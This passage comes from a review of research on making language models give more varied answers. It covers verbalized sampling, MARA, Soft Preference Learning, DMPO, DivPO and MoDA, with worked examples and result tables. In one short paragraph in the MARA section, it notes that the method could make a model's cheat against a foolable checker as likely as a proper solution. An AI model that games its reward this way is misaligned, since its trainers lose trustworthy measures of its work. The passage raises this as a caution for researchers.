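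Plain lists and the basic version of verbalized sampling lowered the quality scores given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although less so for larger models. Two more elaborate versions raised quality in larger models. One asked the model to reason before listing its answers, and the other asked for further lists over several turns.

The larger models also gained more variety. The increases for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 1.5–2 times those for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

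Zhang and colleagues also used the prompting methods to generate synthetic training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method, and three small models were fine-tuned on the results. Without this fine-tuning, the small models averaged 32.8% on mathematics tests. Fine-tuning on the repetitive questions from direct requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions from lists raised it to 34.3% and questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

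However, an independent comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for a full list, or worse. On short questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers after 100 attempts with the plain request, but only 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Asking for several answers at once therefore seems to matter more than asking for probabilities, at least when the answers are short.

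### Do the stated probabilities mean anything?

The probabilities can reflect how common an answer is. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, then averaged the results over ten trials. They compared these averages with how often each state appeared in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.12 nats, which is a close match, but the result comes from one model and one easy question.

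The probabilities a model states differ from how often it gives each answer when asked for only one. Models asked directly for a US state kept naming California and Texas. If their stated probabilities had matched that behaviour, sampling from them would have reproduced the collapse.

The probabilities also work partly as an instruction to the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked for answers with probabilities below a threshold, lowering the threshold produced more varied answers. Asking for a "confidence" or a "percentage" also increased variety. The stated figures are therefore useful for drawing from a list, but they can't be read as measured frequencies.

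### Raising the reward for unlikely answers

Verbalized sampling leaves the model unchanged, so people who ask directly still get the usual answer. GX-Chen and colleagues try to make the model's default answers more varied by changing the reward. They start from their result that when two answers earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them.

Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks a good answer z that the reference model gives often. It then raises the reward of every less likely good answer y by just enough to make the two equally likely under the best policy:

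$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose the reference model answers "Pebble" 75% of the time and "Misty" 5%, both names earn a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. Under the usual objective, "Pebble" stays 15 times as likely as "Misty". MARA raises the reward for "Misty" by 0.1 × log 15, or about 0.27, and leaves the reward for poor answers unchanged. In the formula for the best policy, this increase multiplies the odds of "Misty" relative to "Pebble" by 15, so the two names become equally likely.

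GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. It works with either forward or reverse KL and requires only a small change to existing training code.

However, the reference model's preferences among high-scoring answers are sometimes worth keeping. In the earlier example of a checker that a model could fool, those preferences kept cheating rare. If the model sampled a cheat during training, MARA would aim to make it as likely as a proper solution. The method is therefore safest when the reward is hard to fool.

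It also equalises the probabilities of individual answers rather than of ideas. If there are 20 acceptable ways to suggest "Pebble" and two to suggest "Misty", a policy that chose evenly among all 22 would suggest "Pebble" 91% of the time.

### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy with a charge for answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and β sets the strength of both. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

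$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

Setting α equal to β gives the usual objective. When α is larger, the best policy is the usual one with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. This works like a temperature of α/β applied to whole answers instead of single tokens, so it never changes how the answers rank by probability.

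In the earlier case, 60% of raters prefer "Pebble", β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both names equally often. The best policy answers "Pebble" 98% of the time at α = 0.1, 88% at α = 0.2 and 60% at α = 1. Raising β in the usual objective would have the same effect here because the reference model is balanced. If the reference model favoured "Pebble" by 9 to 1 and raters had no preference, the usual objective would keep the odds at 9 to 1 for any β, while setting α to twice β would reduce them to 3 to 1.

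Bad answers gain probability too. At α = 2β, a nonsensical answer that was a million times less likely than the best one becomes only a thousand times less likely, and there are very many nonsensical answers. Slocum and colleagues found that quality eventually fell as α rose, although the text never became mostly nonsense.

Experiments with trained versions of Mistral-7B paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature. In six, it also beat sampling methods that drop unlikely tokens.

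Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Soft Preference Learning also reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy. But a developer has to choose α before training, and the best value for hard problems with many attempts would make a model worse at easy ones with a single attempt.

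### Forward KL on problems the model can already solve

Forward KL used as an ordinary penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety, because a weak penalty still lets small differences in reward dominate. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead applies it only to problems that the model nearly always solves. It samples eight answers to each problem before training to find them. On these problems, the model gets no reward and learns to keep giving the correct answers it gave before training. On the others, it gets an ordinary RLVR reward with no penalty.

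This amounts to SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. No reward competes with the penalty on those problems, so the weakness of an ordinary forward-KL penalty doesn't apply there. They also tried Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL.

The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries. Bird supplied the training questions and separate test questions, while Spider is a different set of databases. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in 16 attempts.

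| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| JS divergence, all problems in both groups | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

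Forward KL did no better than reverse KL on Bird with 16 attempts. It did better on Spider, but recovered less than half of what GRPO had lost. Only the version in the last row beat the starting model on Bird with 16 attempts, and it lost some single-answer accuracy in doing so.

The method was better at protecting unrelated skills. When Li, Zhou and colleagues tested the query-writing models on mathematics, allowing many attempts at each problem, the starting model averaged 60.4%, GRPO 52.4%, reverse KL 48.5% and forward KL 61.0%. This is good evidence that practising old answers prevents forgetting. It is weaker evidence about variety, because a model can also score lower over repeated attempts if it has forgotten how to solve a problem.

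### Matching a distribution within each group of answers

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) aim for variety on the problems that earn the reward. Their method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and gives each one a target share proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. It calculates the policy's own shares from the average log-probability per token, then adds the squared differences between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

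Suppose three answers earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and τ is 1. Their target shares are 42%, 42% and 16%. If the policy's shares are 58%, 21% and 21%, the extra loss pushes the second answer's share up and the other two down, even though the first answer is correct. The method can only balance answers that the policy still samples, so it can't bring back one that has disappeared.

Tests of DMPO used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters and problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The score compares each solution with one from a conventional solver, so a route 25% longer than the solver's scores 0.8. An invalid route scores 0. DMPO averaged 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems that included images, DMPO averaged 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. On mathematics tests, the averages were 44.5% for DMPO and 42.5% for GRPO.

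These are useful gains in quality, but the main results don't measure how many different solutions either model found. DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, which Li, Li and colleagues interpret as more confident reasoning. When they replaced the squared difference with JS divergence, DMPO scored 38.6% on problems with images, barely above GRPO. The improvement therefore depends on the details of the loss, and it isn't clear that greater variety caused it.

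### Choosing more varied training data

Developers can also change the training examples without changing the objective. Broader SFT data restored some of the variety that Olmo 3 had lost, and fine-tuning on human answers moved other models towards human levels of variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build training data, describes a related method called Spectrum Tuning, which trains models on many different valid outputs. If the examples for the kitten prompt contain 50 names, a model has to spread its probability over all of them to predict the examples well.

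Preference data can favour variety too. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) samples many answers to a prompt and scores their quality. It then uses DPO to train the model to prefer a rare, high-quality answer over a common, low-quality one. Suppose 20 sampled names are 14 of "Pebble", one of "Thimble", four of "Earl Grey" and one of "Grey Cat", and only "Pebble" and "Thimble" score well. "Thimble" would be the winner and "Earl Grey" the loser, so training would encourage uncommon good names without rewarding strange ones.

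Song also describes methods that give unusual answers more weight in training, or reward novelty and surprise along with usefulness. The rarest answers are often rare because they are bad, so all of these methods depend on an accurate quality score.

### Training a model to play numbered roles

A model that varies every answer is a poor source of facts, so *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes variety optional. Its method, MoDA, adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the model's instructions and trains the model to answer the same request differently in each of six numbered roles. Without that line, the model answers normally.

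Each answer gets one reward for quality and another for its embedding distance from the closest of the other five. If the reward used the average distance instead, one strange answer could raise it even if the other five were identical. An answer gets the distance reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Penalties discourage long answers and switching languages, which are easy ways to make answers look different.

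The experiments compared MoDA with DivPO and with DARLING, which multiplies a quality score by a variety score. All three started from Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended requests and the average accuracy on seven general tests. MoDA was not given a role for these seven tests.

| Version | Distance between answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, reasoning off | 0.132 | 62.9% |
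| DARLING, reasoning off | 0.203 | 57.9% |
| DivPO, reasoning off | 0.274 | 66.2% |
| MoDA, reasoning off | 0.482 | 73.2% |
| Starting model, reasoning on | 0.136 | 75.8% |
| DivPO, reasoning on | 0.200 | 71.7% |
| MoDA, reasoning on | 0.909 | 76.8% |

MoDA gave the most varied answers without reducing average accuracy. Training increased the distance by 77% compared with adding the same role instructions to an untrained model, so the roles alone didn't produce this result. When training rewarded variety but not quality, accuracy collapsed with the roles in use.

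The accuracy figures need some caution because two multiple-choice tests account for most of the rise with reasoning off, and the starting model had done far worse on both without reasoning than with it. The accuracy tests also don't measure the quality of the varied answers. On NoveltyBench, where the researchers scored those answers, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 with reasoning off but fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with reasoning on.

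A distance of 0.909 may also be too high. Jiang and colleagues found distances of about 0.8–0.9 between answers to entirely different requests, whereas answers to the same request should at least share a subject. The two studies may have used different embedding models, so the comparison is rough. But MoDA's training directly rewards embedding distance, and a model can learn to increase this distance without becoming more useful.

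In one of the paper's examples, MoDA reduced repetition but did not eliminate it. Asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. MoDA's six roles gave six different books, but three had titles beginning "The Night" and a fourth was *The Midnight Library*.

*PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to give varied answers on demand. It reports that the model keeps more variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming than a model trained with ordinary SFT.

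### Independent tests and use by developers

Other researchers have tested verbalized sampling, DivPO and DARLING, with mixed results. The tests of DivPO and DARLING were run by the developers of a competing method, who had more reason to tune their own method. They also tested String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that has a model generate a random string before it answers. In 100 attempts to name a shade of blue, it produced 16 different shades, compared with 18 from the unmodified model and 40 from MoDA.

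None of the works discussed here repeats the experiments on MARA, Soft Preference Learning, DMPO or MoDA. Most of the training experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although Li, Zhou and colleagues also trained one with 32 billion. Larger models may respond differently, particularly if they have had far more post-training.

These works also do not report that a developer used any of the training methods in a released assistant. This is only weak evidence that no developer has, because developers publish few details of their post-training.
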